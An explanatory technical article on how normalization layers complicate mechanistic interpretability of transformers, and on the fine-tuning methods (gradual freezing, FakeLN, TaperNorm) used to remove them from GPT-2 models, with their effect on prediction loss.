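# Removing or replacing normalization layers to make transformers easier to interpret

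## What do normalization layers do, and why do they hinder interpretability?

Almost all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer represents each token of a text (a word or a piece of a word) as a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers gradually turns these vectors into a prediction of the next token. Normalization layers at many points in the stack rescale the vectors to a standard size. They stabilize and speed up training, and practically every large language model has them.

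Normalization layers also stay active after training, which makes mechanistic interpretability harder. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a trained network computes, part by part. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Researchers need to be able to state what each part contributes, but rescaling makes each part's contribution depend on all the others. To avoid this, they can fine-tune a finished model (train it a little further) until it works without normalization, or train a model with a substitute such as Dynamic Tanh, which acts on each number in the vector separately.

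### The stream and the layers around it

Most of this research uses Elhage and colleagues' description of a transformer. Each token has one running vector, called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector, to which GPT-2 adds a vector for the token's position. The stream then passes through a series of blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer. The attention layer's heads move information between tokens, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each token separately. Each layer "reads" the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding its result.

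Because layers only ever add, the stream at any depth is an exact sum, which Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes as

$$x = \text{emb} + \text{pos} + \sum_{c} \Delta_c$$

where $\Delta_c$ is the write of component $c$, and the sum runs over all components so far. In GPT-2 small, the model that recurs most in this literature, $x$ has 768 coordinates. After the last block an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

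A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behavior. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Circuit Tracing*, where a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and the model predicts "Sally" the next time "Aunt" appears. Two attention heads can do this together. An early head records, at each token, which token came before it. A later head uses this record to find the token that followed the previous "Aunt" and copies it.

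The additive stream makes such circuits tractable. If every step between the input and the logits were linear, one could expand the model into a sum of paths, each running from an input token through some components to the logits, and study each path separately. Elhage and colleagues did this for toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, holding the attention patterns fixed. They left out normalization, reasoning that it merges into the neighboring weights "up to a variable scaling", but that scaling causes most of the difficulty that normalization creates for interpretability.

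### What the layers compute

GPT-2 has a normalization layer before the attention layer and the MLP in each block, and another before the unembedding (Heimersheim, 2024, *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*). GPT-2 small has twelve blocks, so it has 25 normalization layers. Researchers call this arrangement pre-norm. Each normalization layer acts on the copy of the stream that the next layer reads and does not change the stream itself, so the sum above stays exact.

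GPT-2 uses LayerNorm (LN). For a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates,

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta, \qquad \mu=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i} x_i, \qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i}(x_i-\mu)^2+\epsilon}$$

The layer subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $\gamma$ and adds a learned bias $\beta$. The symbol $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, around $10^{-5}$, that prevents division by zero. Newer model families, among them Llama, Mistral and Qwen according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), use the simpler RMSNorm, which drops the mean and the bias:

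$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)}\odot\gamma, \qquad \text{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i} x_i^2}$$

Most of this is harmless. Suppose the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ and adds a vector $b$. Writing $C$ for the matrix that subtracts the mean,

$$W\,\text{LN}(x)+b \;=\; \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,\big[\,W\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\,C\,\big]\,x \;+\; \big[\,W\beta+b\,\big]$$

Both brackets contain only fixed numbers, so one can compute them once, store them as the layer's new weights and bias, and delete the mean subtraction, the gain and the bias from the model without changing any output. This is called folding, and the interpretability library TransformerLens has an option for it. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) describes how to move the mean subtraction upstream instead, by centering the weights of the earlier linear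 layers. The vectors then arrive with mean zero, and RMSNorm can replace LN. LN and RMSNorm therefore pose nearly the same problem for interpretability, and Heimersheim uses one name for both.

The factor $1/\sigma(x)$ can't be folded into a fixed weight matrix because the model recomputes it for every token from the vector being rescaled. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with batch normalization, an older technique that becomes a linear map after training.

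Suppose an RMSNorm with gain 1 and negligible $\epsilon$ is applied to a stream with three coordinates. The vector (3, 4, 0) has a mean square of 25/3, so the layer divides it by an RMS of about 2.89 and outputs about (1.04, 1.39, 0). If another component adds 12 to the third coordinate, the RMS rises to about 7.51 and the output becomes about (0.40, 0.53, 1.60). The first two outputs fall by more than 60 percent, even though the first two coordinates of the stream did not change.

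### Three complaints

Researchers openly complain about normalization layers. Heimersheim quotes a 2023 note by Olah and colleagues that mentions "reason #78 for why interpretability researchers hate LayerNorm", and groups most of the reasons into three categories.

One problem is that we can't read a direction in the stream directly as a change to the logits. Without the final normalization layer, a component that writes $c$ would add $W_U c$ to the logits, regardless of what else the stream contained. With the layer (and its gain folded away), the contribution is $W_U c/\sigma$, and $\sigma$ depends on the entire stream. In the example, a logit that reads only the first coordinate gets 1.04 from a write of 3 in one case and 0.40 from the same write in the other. Removing $c$ also changes $\sigma$, which changes the contribution of everything left in the stream. This complicates the logit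 lens, which applies the unembedding to the stream partway through the model, and direct logit attribution (DLA), which applies it to the output of a single component. Heimersheim also lists attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation with one from another prompt.

The second complaint is that the paths are not independent. Every path crosses at least one normalization layer, and each crossing multiplies it by a factor $1/\sigma$ that depends on everything written to that stream so far, including writes that belong to other paths. According to Baroni and colleagues, each component therefore affects almost every component downstream of it through the scale. These connections are not visible in the weights. Wang, for example, scores how strongly one component can pass information to another by comparing the directions the first writes to with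 the directions the second reads from. On that score, a component that writes only to the third coordinate has no connection to one that reads only the first two, but in the example the first still cuts the second's input by more than half.

Normalization layers may also contribute to the model's computation. An analyst can approximate normalization if it only keeps numbers in a convenient range, but if the model uses the division as a step in its computation, the approximation leaves out part of how the model works. Heimersheim complains that nobody knew which was the case before anyone had tried to remove the layers from a capable model.

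One concern is that normalization can itself do nonlinear computation. In *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, Winsor (2022) built small networks in which normalization was the only nonlinear operation. One had layers three neurons wide, in the order linear, normalize, linear, normalize, linear. It had to separate two classes of points that wind around each other in a spiral, which no linear classifier can do. The network learned to move the points around on a sphere until one class formed a cap and the other a ring around it, so that a flat plane could roughly separate them.

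A linear layer before the normalization can produce two kinds of nonlinearity. If it stretches the data along one axis, the normalization bunches points up at the two ends of that axis, roughly like taking the sign of a number. A range of temperatures would collapse into "hot" and "cold". If the linear layer shifts the data first, the normalization folds it, roughly like taking an absolute value, so very hot and very cold end up together, away from ordinary temperatures. In *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*, Ni, Guo and colleagues later generalized this by proving that a network made only of linear maps and LN, with three neurons per layer, can correctly classify any $m$ samples under any assignment of labels, provided the number of LN layers can grow in proportion to $m$.

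These results establish what normalization could compute, but they are little evidence of what it does compute in a language model, which has many other nonlinear parts and no obvious need to use this one for computation. Two further claims are closer to real models. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, argue that LN is crucial to what the attention layer after it can express, contrary to the common belief that it only keeps activations and gradients in range. Heimersheim also cites a 2024 suggestion by Stolfo and colleagues that language models use LN to regulate how confident their predictions are. The example shows one way to do this, because a large write in a direction that does not directly affect the logits shrinks all of them through LN and so flattens the prediction.

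### Freezing the scale

Most researchers work around the problem by running the model on a prompt, recording $\sigma$ at every normalization layer and every token, and treating those values as constants for the rest of the analysis. With $\sigma$ constant, each normalization layer is a linear map plus a constant, so the sum over paths is valid again. Heimersheim names Bricken and colleagues, McDougall and colleagues, and Kissane and colleagues among those who have linearized LN this way.

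Recent circuit tracing also relies on freezing the normalization denominators. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic replace a model's MLPs with transcoders, which are trained to imitate the MLPs using many sparsely active, more readable "features". They add error terms to make up the difference between the imitation and the original on the prompt under study, and they freeze both the attention patterns and the normalization denominators. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms, which can be drawn as a graph. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applies the method to the open Qwen-3 models, where tracing one prompt takes between a few seconds and a minute or two. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same freezing step for Gemma-3-4b-it, an open model that takes images as well as text.

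Freezing the scale at the value recorded on a prompt doesn't change the model's output on that prompt. In the example, with the divisor held at 7.51, the component that wrote (3, 4, 0) gets credit for (0.40, 0.53, 0), the one that wrote (0, 0, 12) gets credit for (0, 0, 1.60), and the two add up to the true output. But if we remove the second component, the frozen version predicts that the first two outputs stay at 0.40 and 0.53, when they actually go back up to 1.04 and 1.39. Freezing correctly divides the output among components at a given scale, but leaves out each component's effect on that scale. The resulting error depends on the model and is large in GPT-2 Small, where Baroni and colleagues found that frozen-scale attributions for attention heads miss the true direct effect by about half its size on average.

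Ameisen and colleagues compare their frozen model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and becomes less accurate farther away. When they perturbed features, their graphs predicted the effects reasonably well a few layers downstream but much less well many layers downstream. Normalization is only one possible cause, since the frozen attention patterns and imperfect transcoders could produce the same errors.

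Freezing each token's own scale differs from replacing $\sigma$ with one average value for all tokens. Using the average changes the model itself, and Heimersheim reports that GPT-2 small does not work at all if one does this in every layer without further training.

### Privileged bases

Normalization also affects whether it makes sense to interpret single coordinates of the residual stream. A vector's coordinates depend on a choice of axes, called a basis. A basis is privileged when the architecture or the training singles it out, so that its axes may carry meaning that random directions do not. The neurons inside an MLP have a privileged basis because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream supposedly has none, because rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would change its coordinates but leave the model's outputs the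 same. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) identifies LN as the one notable exception in the forward pass of a standard transformer. Subtracting the mean singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, and a separate gain for each coordinate singles out the axes. An RMSNorm with one shared gain does neither, since it depends on the vector's length, which rotation leaves unchanged. For example, (3, 4, 0) and its rotated copy (5, 0, 0) have the same RMS. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah trained a model with this version, and it performed as well as the one with LN, but a few of its coordinates still took on extreme values, as they do in ordinary transformers. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, the training algorithm, which normalizes the update to each weight separately and so can favor the axes even where the architecture does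 not.

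## How can normalization be removed from a trained model?

Folding takes care of everything in a normalization layer except the division by $\sigma$. To get rid of the division as well, researchers replace $\sigma$ with a constant, which turns the whole layer into a fixed affine map, and then fine-tune the model until its other weights have adapted. Baroni and colleagues call the replacement layer FakeLN:

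$$\text{FakeLN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma_{\text{avg}}}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

where $\sigma_{\text{avg}}$ is an average of $\sigma$ over many tokens.

Dividing by the constant removes the nonlinearity immediately, but it also gives the next layer inputs of the wrong size. In the earlier example, RMSNorm turned the 3 in (3, 4, 0) into 1.04 and the 3 in (3, 4, 12) into 0.40. Dividing by the average of the two RMS values, about 5.20, gives 0.58 both times, so the third coordinate no longer affects the first. But the next layer was trained on inputs like 1.04 and 0.40, so its input is now 44 percent too small in the first case and 44 percent too large in the second.

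Fine-tuning repairs this. The model goes back to its ordinary training task, predicting the next token of web text, and all of its weights can change. One of them is the gain $\gamma$, which multiplies the same quantity that $\sigma_{\text{avg}}$ divides. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* (2024), Heimersheim's first write-up of the method, notes that the two are interchangeable. Training can therefore correct a badly chosen constant, provided that the switch doesn't damage the model beyond recovery. Most of the details in the methods below are meant to make the switch less disruptive.

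Heimersheim had some reason to expect that a constant could replace $\sigma$. Earlier measurements had shown that $\sigma$ varies little between inputs, except at the first token of a prompt and at end-of-text tokens, which mark the boundary between two documents. The alternative was to train a model without normalization from the start, but the only such language models available were tiny, such as the four-layer TinyModel. The write-up cites hearsay that training larger models this way is very hard or impossible.

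### Why the layers can't all go at once

Heimersheim tried the obvious procedure, freezing all 25 normalization layers of GPT-2 Small at once and then fine-tuning, but the loss either became NaN ("not a number", an undefined numerical result) or stayed far above 20 permanently. The loss here is cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. GPT-2 Small normally has a loss of around 3, and guessing uniformly among its roughly 50,000 tokens would give about 10.8, so a loss above 20 is far worse than chance.

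The likely reason is that the errors compound. If only one normalization layer is frozen, the attention layer or MLP after it gets an input of the wrong size and writes the wrong amount to the residual stream. The next working normalization layer limits the damage by dividing by the stream's actual size. If every layer is frozen, no later layer makes this correction. The wrong-sized write changes the stream's standard deviation, but later layers still use constants from the intact model, so the mismatch can grow through the twelve blocks. Baroni and colleagues attribute the breakdowns in their own runs to the same kind of mismatch between frozen and actual standard deviations.

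The first token adds to the problem because its standard deviation is many times larger than that of other tokens. Dividing its vector by an average suited to the others leaves it several times too large.

### One layer at a time

Heimersheim removed the normalization layers gradually. The procedure starts with about 200 steps of ordinary fine-tuning with all the layers in place, because the downloaded GPT-2 does badly on the new data for about the first ten steps. It then freezes one layer, trains for a while, freezes the next, and so on.

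According to the write-up, each freeze made the loss jump from about 3.0 to 3.5, and sometimes to around 5.0. After 10 to 100 steps, it usually returned to between 3.0 and 3.1. When too much changed at once, the loss rose to around 8 and usually never recovered. There is no sharp loss threshold for recovery, since the later paper also mentions spikes to around 20 from which the model recovered.

The procedure treats the normalization layer before attention as two layers, one for queries and keys and one for values. An attention head computes all three vectors from each token. Queries and keys determine how much each token attends to each other token, and values determine what information moves between them. An implementation can therefore use the constant for the queries and keys while still using the true $\sigma$ for the values. Heimersheim found the value path much more sensitive to this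 replacement, and training was more stable when the query/key path was replaced first. One possible explanation is that queries and keys only affect how a head divides its attention, and the shares always add up to one, whereas doubling the values doubles the head's output.

With this split, GPT-2 Small has 37 normalizations to freeze: those on the 12 MLP inputs, 12 query/key inputs and 12 value inputs, and the final one before the unembedding. Heimersheim froze them in that order. Freezing the final normalization last raised the loss only slightly, much less than freezing it first did. In one run that started with the final normalization, the loss was still 3.138 after 400 steps, although that run also skipped the initial phase of ordinary fine-tuning. The order of the blocks seemed to matter less. Removing the MLP normalization layers in different orders changed the loss during training,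 but the runs ended with about the same loss. Heimersheim reports choosing the order that felt right after a few tries, without a systematic search.

The first token and the end-of-text tokens get their own constant. Heimersheim used 16 prompts to compute one average over the first tokens and another over all the rest. Every frozen layer divides the first token by the first-token average. The value path also divides end-of-text tokens by it, and Heimersheim reports that every attempt to freeze the value path failed until this second exception was added. There is no particular reason for the first-token average to fit end-of-text tokens, and Heimersheim wonders whether it helps simply because it is larger.

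The procedure must eventually remove these exceptions, because a layer whose divisor depends on the token's position or identity is still not one fixed affine map, so an analyst can't fold it into the next layer's weights. Near the end of fine-tuning, the procedure switches the exceptional tokens to the ordinary constant, first the end-of-text tokens and then the first position, and lets the model adapt again.

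Heimersheim published five schedules, which give some idea of how much the pace of removal matters. The most abrupt one froze all the layers inside the blocks at step 50, with the exceptions still in place, and left only the final layer for later. The model didn't break, which suggests that breaking depends on more than the number of layers frozen together, but its loss on held-out web text never dropped below 3.1 afterwards. The best schedule froze one MLP or query/key input every 20 steps and one value input every 30 steps. It reached the final layer at step 1,040, then removed the end-of-text exceptions at step 1,060 and the first-token exceptions at step 1,160. Another schedule made every removal at a separate step, including that of each exception. This avoided large spikes in the loss but produced a slightly worse model than the best schedule did.

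Most of these runs took around 1,000 steps of 491,520 tokens each, or about 500 million tokens per run. A run of that length takes about two hours on a single A100, a data-center graphics processor. In two of the runs, the loss started to rise slowly again near the end, long after the last normalization layer had been removed, and Heimersheim could not explain why.

The last step is to fold each normalization layer inside the blocks into the weights that follow it. This works as it does for the linear parts of a normal LN, except that the new weights also include the constant $1/\sigma_{\text{avg}}$. The final layer can't be folded this way in the standard GPT-2 code, which uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. Changing the matrix for the unembedding would also change the embedding, and the unembedding has no bias term to absorb $\beta$. The write-up therefore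 keeps the final layer as a linear map before the unembedding.

Heimersheim left the LN code in place but disabled it, so that people can load the result as an ordinary GPT-2. The released file sets $\epsilon$, the constant that normally prevents division by zero, to $10^{12}$. The residual stream's variance is negligible by comparison, so the layer always divides by about $10^6$, and a gain of $10^6$ cancels the division. TransformerLens overwrites $\epsilon$ when it loads a model, which breaks this workaround. A reader of the write-up posted code that restores the value, along with a version that deletes the layers.

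### Scaling up to GPT-2 XL

Heimersheim's experiment left open whether the method would work on larger models. Baroni and colleagues, including Heimersheim, extended it to all four GPT-2 models: Small (12 blocks), Medium (24), Large (36) and XL (48). XL has 1.5 billion parameters and 97 normalization layers.

They removed normalization in the same order, from the MLP inputs, the query/key inputs, the value inputs and then the final layer, but much faster. In GPT-2 Small they froze the normalization at one MLP or query/key input every 2 steps and at one value input every 3. They froze the final normalization layer at step 104 and let the model recover until step 300. In XL the gaps were 4 and 6 steps, the final normalization layer was frozen at step 722, and the released model comes from step 800. At about half a million tokens per step, training took roughly 157 million tokens for Small,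 about a third of what Heimersheim had used, and roughly 413 million for XL.

The original method did not work on all the larger models, although accounts differ on where it stopped working. The paper reports that an early version without the auxiliary loss worked for Small but not for larger models. In their LessWrong post, the same researchers report that the original method worked unmodified on Small and Medium but broke down on Large and XL. In both accounts, the method failed because gradients exploded. The training algorithm uses gradients to calculate how to change each weight, so when they become enormous, a single update can wreck the model.

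Training was most often unstable while the researchers were removing normalization from the value path, especially in GPT-2 Large and XL. Sometimes the gradients grew over several steps, and wider gaps between removals helped. Other times the model failed in a single step. Normalization was much easier to remove from the MLP inputs and the query/key inputs. In some runs, the researchers could remove it from all blocks at once for each of these groups, but the value inputs always needed gaps. This fits what Heimersheim had found on GPT-2 Small.

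Baroni and colleagues made two main changes. The first was to keep recomputing the averages during training, so that each layer is frozen at a current value. Heimersheim had computed them all in advance, but fine-tuning and earlier removals change the residual stream, so a constant could be out of date by the time its layer was frozen. An outdated constant makes the switch more abrupt and leads to large weight updates.

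The researchers tried several ways to get a reliable current value. They first used only the batch of text the model was processing. Large models leave little memory for big batches, so a few unrepresentative texts could skew the average and destabilize the run. They then tried a sliding window over recent batches and finally settled on an exponential moving average, which updates a running value slightly with each new batch, so older batches gradually count for less.

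The second change is an auxiliary loss, an extra term that training minimizes along with the prediction loss. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spread}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma_{t}-\hat\sigma)^2\big]$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of token $t$ at the final normalization layer, and $\hat\sigma$ is the average over the ordinary tokens in the batch, leaving out first tokens, end-of-text tokens and padding. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.1 for Small and Medium, 0.03 for Large and 0.01 for XL. The penalty is zero if every token has the same standard deviation, in which case dividing by the average would give exactly the same result as real normalization.

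This auxiliary loss addresses a problem with the first token. Baroni and colleagues found that the original code hadn't applied the first-token exception correctly. Fixing the bug made removal smoother for a while, but withdrawing the exception at the end then almost always caused a loss spike from which the model couldn't recover. Large and XL also kept breaking down spontaneously. An exception lets the first token stay very different from the others throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to adjust to the entire difference at once when the exception ends. The auxiliary loss instead pushes the first token's standard deviation toward the others during training. The published removal schedules end with the final layer and have no step for withdrawing exceptions.

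Even with both changes, the loss can still spike and ruin a run, and the researchers found it useful to save the model regularly so that they could restart from before a failure. For the larger models, they had to retune settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update. They lowered it from $6\times10^{-4}$ for Small and Medium to $10^{-4}$ for XL. The reported 1.5 GPU-hours for Small and 26 for XL cover only the final fine-tuning run. They exclude the failed runs and the search for workable settings, which the researchers describe as compute-intensive.

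### Fading the layers out together

Both of these procedures switch each layer off abruptly. Heimersheim had briefly explored a gentler option, which mixes the real $\sigma$ with the constant and slowly gives the constant more weight, and suggested that it might reduce the spikes. Kanavalau and colleagues develop a similar idea into a method called TaperNorm. Each layer computes a normalized output and a merely rescaled output, and a number $g$ between 0 and 1, the gate, determines the mixture. For RMSNorm the formula is

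$$\text{TaperNorm}(x;g) = g\,\frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)}\odot\gamma \;+\; (1-g)\,c\,x\odot\tilde\gamma$$

At $g=1$ this is ordinary RMSNorm. At $g=0$ only the second term remains, which multiplies $x$ by the constant $c$ and a learned gain $\tilde\gamma$, both the same for every token. The LN version for GPT-2 also subtracts the mean in both terms and adds the bias $\beta$.

Training begins with the gate at 1. During this phase each layer collects the statistics needed to choose $c$, so that the second term resembles the first as closely as possible when the fade begins. The second gain starts as a copy of the first, and $c$ minimizes the average squared difference between the two outputs. Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives

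$$c^\star = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x\odot\gamma\rVert^2/\text{RMS}(x)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x\odot\gamma\rVert^2\big]}$$

This is a weighted average of $1/\text{RMS}(x)$, in which long vectors count for more. For the two example vectors, with all gains equal to 1, it is about 0.16, which is equivalent to dividing by about 6.2. That divisor is closer to the longer vector's RMS than the plain average of 5.2 is. A few unusually large tokens can therefore shift the constant away from the value that suits the other tokens. The constant $c$ then stays fixed, but both gains remain trainable and can compensate.

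After this, the gate falls from 1 to 0 along a cosine curve, fastest in the middle. One gate controls all the layers to be removed. In the example, if the gains don't change, the first coordinate's outputs start at 1.04 and 0.40, reach 0.76 and 0.44 halfway through the fade, and are both 0.48 at the end. The dependence on the third coordinate disappears gradually while the other weights adjust. This probably explains why TaperNorm can treat all the layers at once, even though freezing them all in a single step destroys the model. No single training step changes any layer by much, and every layer still does some normalizing for most of the fade.

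TaperNorm comes in two versions. Internal-Taper removes the normalization inside the blocks but keeps the final normalization layer, while All-Taper removes that layer too, leaving an LN-free model. Kanavalau and colleagues prefer Internal-Taper because it trains more reliably. All-Taper is more relevant to interpretability, because direct logit attribution still requires freezing a scale if the final normalization layer remains.

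Taking out the final layer creates a new problem, because the model can then reduce its prediction loss simply by making its last vectors longer, which inflates the logits. To prevent this, the researchers add their own auxiliary loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(s(x_t)-s_{\text{tgt}})^2\big]$$

Here $s$ is the RMS of the last residual-stream vector, or its standard deviation in a model with LN. The target $s_{\text{tgt}}$ is the average value of $s$ just before the fade begins, and stays fixed afterwards. Vectors are pushed to shrink if $s$ is above the target and to grow if it is below.

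The fixed-target loss closely resembles the one Baroni and colleagues use, but theirs compares each token's standard deviation with the current average, so it makes the standard deviations similar without holding them at a particular size. If every token's standard deviation rose from 10 to 1,000 during training, their penalty would be zero both before and after, while the fixed-target loss would penalize the change heavily.

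When the gate reaches 0, one can fold the remaining map into the next layer. If that layer multiplies by $W$, the new matrix is $c\,W\,\text{diag}(\tilde\gamma)$, with an extra factor for the mean subtraction in the LN version. The bias folds in as before. Folding also makes the model slightly faster. An Internal-Taper model with about 30 million parameters generated text 10 to 14 percent faster than the same model with RMSNorm before folding, and 15 to 18 percent faster after.

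On GPT-2, Kanavalau and colleagues reused most of Baroni and colleagues' fine-tuning settings and timed the fade to match their removal schedule. The fade runs from step 25 to step 100 in GPT-2 Small and from step 50 to step 700 in GPT-2 XL. The final losses are in the same range as those of the FakeLN models. TaperNorm is simpler to schedule because it needs only a start and an end instead of a list of removals. Because the schedules were matched, these experiments can't show whether it could also finish sooner.

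| | Original protocol | FakeLN protocol | TaperNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained models | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Small to XL | GPT-2 Small to XL |
| Source of the constant | Average over 16 prompts, computed in advance | Moving average, updated during training | Least-squares fit just before the fade |
| Transition | Mostly one layer at a time, abrupt | One layer at a time, abrupt | All chosen layers together, gradual |
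| Auxiliary loss | None | Pulls tokens toward the batch average | Pulls tokens toward a fixed target |
| Treatment of the first token | Separate constant, withdrawn late | Covered by the auxiliary loss | Covered by the auxiliary loss |
| Fine-tuning for GPT-2 Small | About 1,000 steps | 300 steps | 300 steps |

### Models other than GPT-2

All published removals of normalization from trained language models used GPT-2, a model family from 2019. Baroni and colleagues also started on Pythia, a family of open research models, but ran out of time. Their slides for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, give no Pythia results and still list as an open question whether removal generalizes "beyond GPT-2 XL (and Pythia)". No one appears to have published a removal from a trained Llama, Qwen or Gemma model.

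The researchers have narrowed their claims accordingly. The July 2025 version concluded that LN "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The conference version, more narrowly titled *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, concludes only that LN is not essential for comparable performance "in these models".

Kanavalau and colleagues came closest to testing removal on a newer architecture in the other half of their work. They trained small transformers with RMSNorm and other modern components on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and faded out the normalization during this initial training. The models had eight blocks and between 1 and 30 million parameters. The gate stayed at 1 for the first 5 percent of the steps and fell to 0 over the rest. Removal worked at every size, although one of the six All-Taper runs with 9 million parameters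 ended with an unusually high loss, and the researchers left it out of their average. This shows that RMSNorm itself does not prevent removal, as expected given how little it differs from LN. But a model that loses its normalization during initial training has much more time to adapt than one that loses it afterward.

Baroni and colleagues expect that supporting other model families would be relatively straightforward. It would require changing the model's code so that it can freeze the query/key and value paths separately, and retuning the settings for each size. Models too large for one GPU would also need distributed training. The amount of data is probably not the main obstacle, since XL has more than ten times as many parameters as Small but needed less than three times as many tokens. Compute grew much faster than data, and the researchers caution that four models are too few to establish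 a scaling law for either.

Stability is harder to predict. In GPT-2, instability came from tokens whose vectors were much larger than the rest, and it got worse in larger models. Kanavalau and colleagues note that they have not tested their method on the extreme activations found in large modern models. Dividing by a constant cannot bring such a vector back into range, so a trained model would have to learn during fine-tuning either to stop producing such vectors or to tolerate them.

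## How much accuracy in predicting text is lost?

GPT-2 models without normalization predict ordinary web text slightly worse than models that keep it. Accuracy is again measured by cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the actual next token. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability (a geometric mean) of $e^{-3}$, or about 5 percent. If the loss rises to 3.03, the typical probability falls from 4.98 to 4.83 percent. Many of the differences in this research are about that small, so the results depend heavily on the choice of comparison.

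### Choosing the comparison

Comparing the LN-free models with the original GPT-2 understates the drop in accuracy, because the LN-free models have had extra training. That training uses OpenWebText, a public re-creation of the web text on which OpenAI trained GPT-2, and a few hundred steps of it improve the model's predictions on held-out parts of the same dataset. For GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues report a loss of 3.101 for the original and a slightly lower 3.080 for the LN-free model. The vanilla fine-tuned model, which gets the same number of steps but keeps all its normalization layers, reaches 3.013, so removing normalization raises the loss by 0.067.

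On other kinds of text, comparing the LN-free model with the original overstates the effect of removing normalization, because fine-tuning also affects the loss. The Pile is a large collection of text that includes program code and legal documents, and fine-tuning on OpenWebText tends to make GPT-2 worse at predicting it. On a filtered version of The Pile, the original GPT-2 Large has a loss of 2.435, the vanilla model 2.507 and the LN-free model 2.516. The LN-free model's loss is 0.081 higher than the original's, but fine-tuning alone accounts for 0.073 of that. Baroni and colleagues report gaps of about 0.03 to 0.1 because they compare each LN-free model with whichever model did best, which on the filtered text is always the original. Compared with the vanilla models, the gaps are between 0.009 and 0.065.

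The vanilla models are also an imperfect control because they were trained without the auxiliary loss that evens out the tokens' standard deviations. The gap therefore includes any accuracy lost because of that term.

### GPT-2 Small

Heimersheim's best LN-free model had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, compared with 2.966 for a model that kept LN and was trained for the same 1,200 steps with the same learning-rate schedule. On The Pile, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Three of the other four schedules for removing LN produced losses within 0.014 of the best one on OpenWebText, and the most abrupt produced a loss of 3.130.

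Heimersheim also tested the models on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model chooses the most plausible of four endings to a short passage. The LN-free model got 29.5 percent right and the vanilla model 30.0 percent. (The paper's text attributes the 30.0 percent to the original GPT-2, but its table lists 29.56 percent for the original and 30.01 percent for the vanilla model.) This result is weak evidence either way, because GPT-2 Small scores only about 5 points above the 25 percent expected from random guessing, and Heimersheim's three vanilla models differed from each other by almost 0.4 points. Heimersheim also compared text from an LN-free model and a vanilla one and found no notable difference in quality.

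Heimersheim used the Chinchilla scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data, to estimate how much smaller a normal model would have to be to do equally badly. At the same compute budget, the gap of 0.05 in loss on The Pile corresponds to shrinking the model by about a fifth, from 117 million to 93 million parameters. This is a rough figure read off published graphs. The gap on OpenWebText is only 0.034 and would correspond to a smaller reduction. Heimersheim calls 0.05 significant by the standards of modern language models and doesn't expect anyone to remove normalization from a production model. The aim was to give researchers a capable model that is easier to study.

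### From Small to XL

The table below gives the losses for all four GPT-2 sizes. The original, vanilla and FakeLN results come from Baroni and colleagues, and Kanavalau and colleagues trained the two TaperNorm versions. Internal-Taper keeps the final normalization layer, so only the last two columns show LN-free models.

| Model and test text | Original | Vanilla | Internal-Taper (final normalization kept) | FakeLN (LN-free) | All-Taper (LN-free) |
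|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, OpenWebText | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.058 | 3.080 | 3.069 |
| Small, Pile-filtered | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.837 | 2.876 | 2.842 |
| Medium, OpenWebText | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.755 | 2.764 | 2.772 |
| Medium, Pile-filtered | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.594 | 2.635 | 2.619 |
| Large, OpenWebText | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.628 | 2.638 | 2.623 |
| Large, Pile-filtered | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.491 | 2.516 | 2.481 |
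| XL, OpenWebText | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.514 | 2.505 | 2.531 |
| XL, Pile-filtered | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.384 | 2.399 | 2.400 |

On OpenWebText, the FakeLN models are between 0.014 and 0.067 worse than the vanilla ones. For comparison, vanilla Medium is 0.274 better than vanilla Small, and removing normalization from Small makes it worse by about a quarter of that difference. Vanilla XL is 0.144 better than vanilla Large, and removing normalization from XL makes it worse by about a sixth of that difference.

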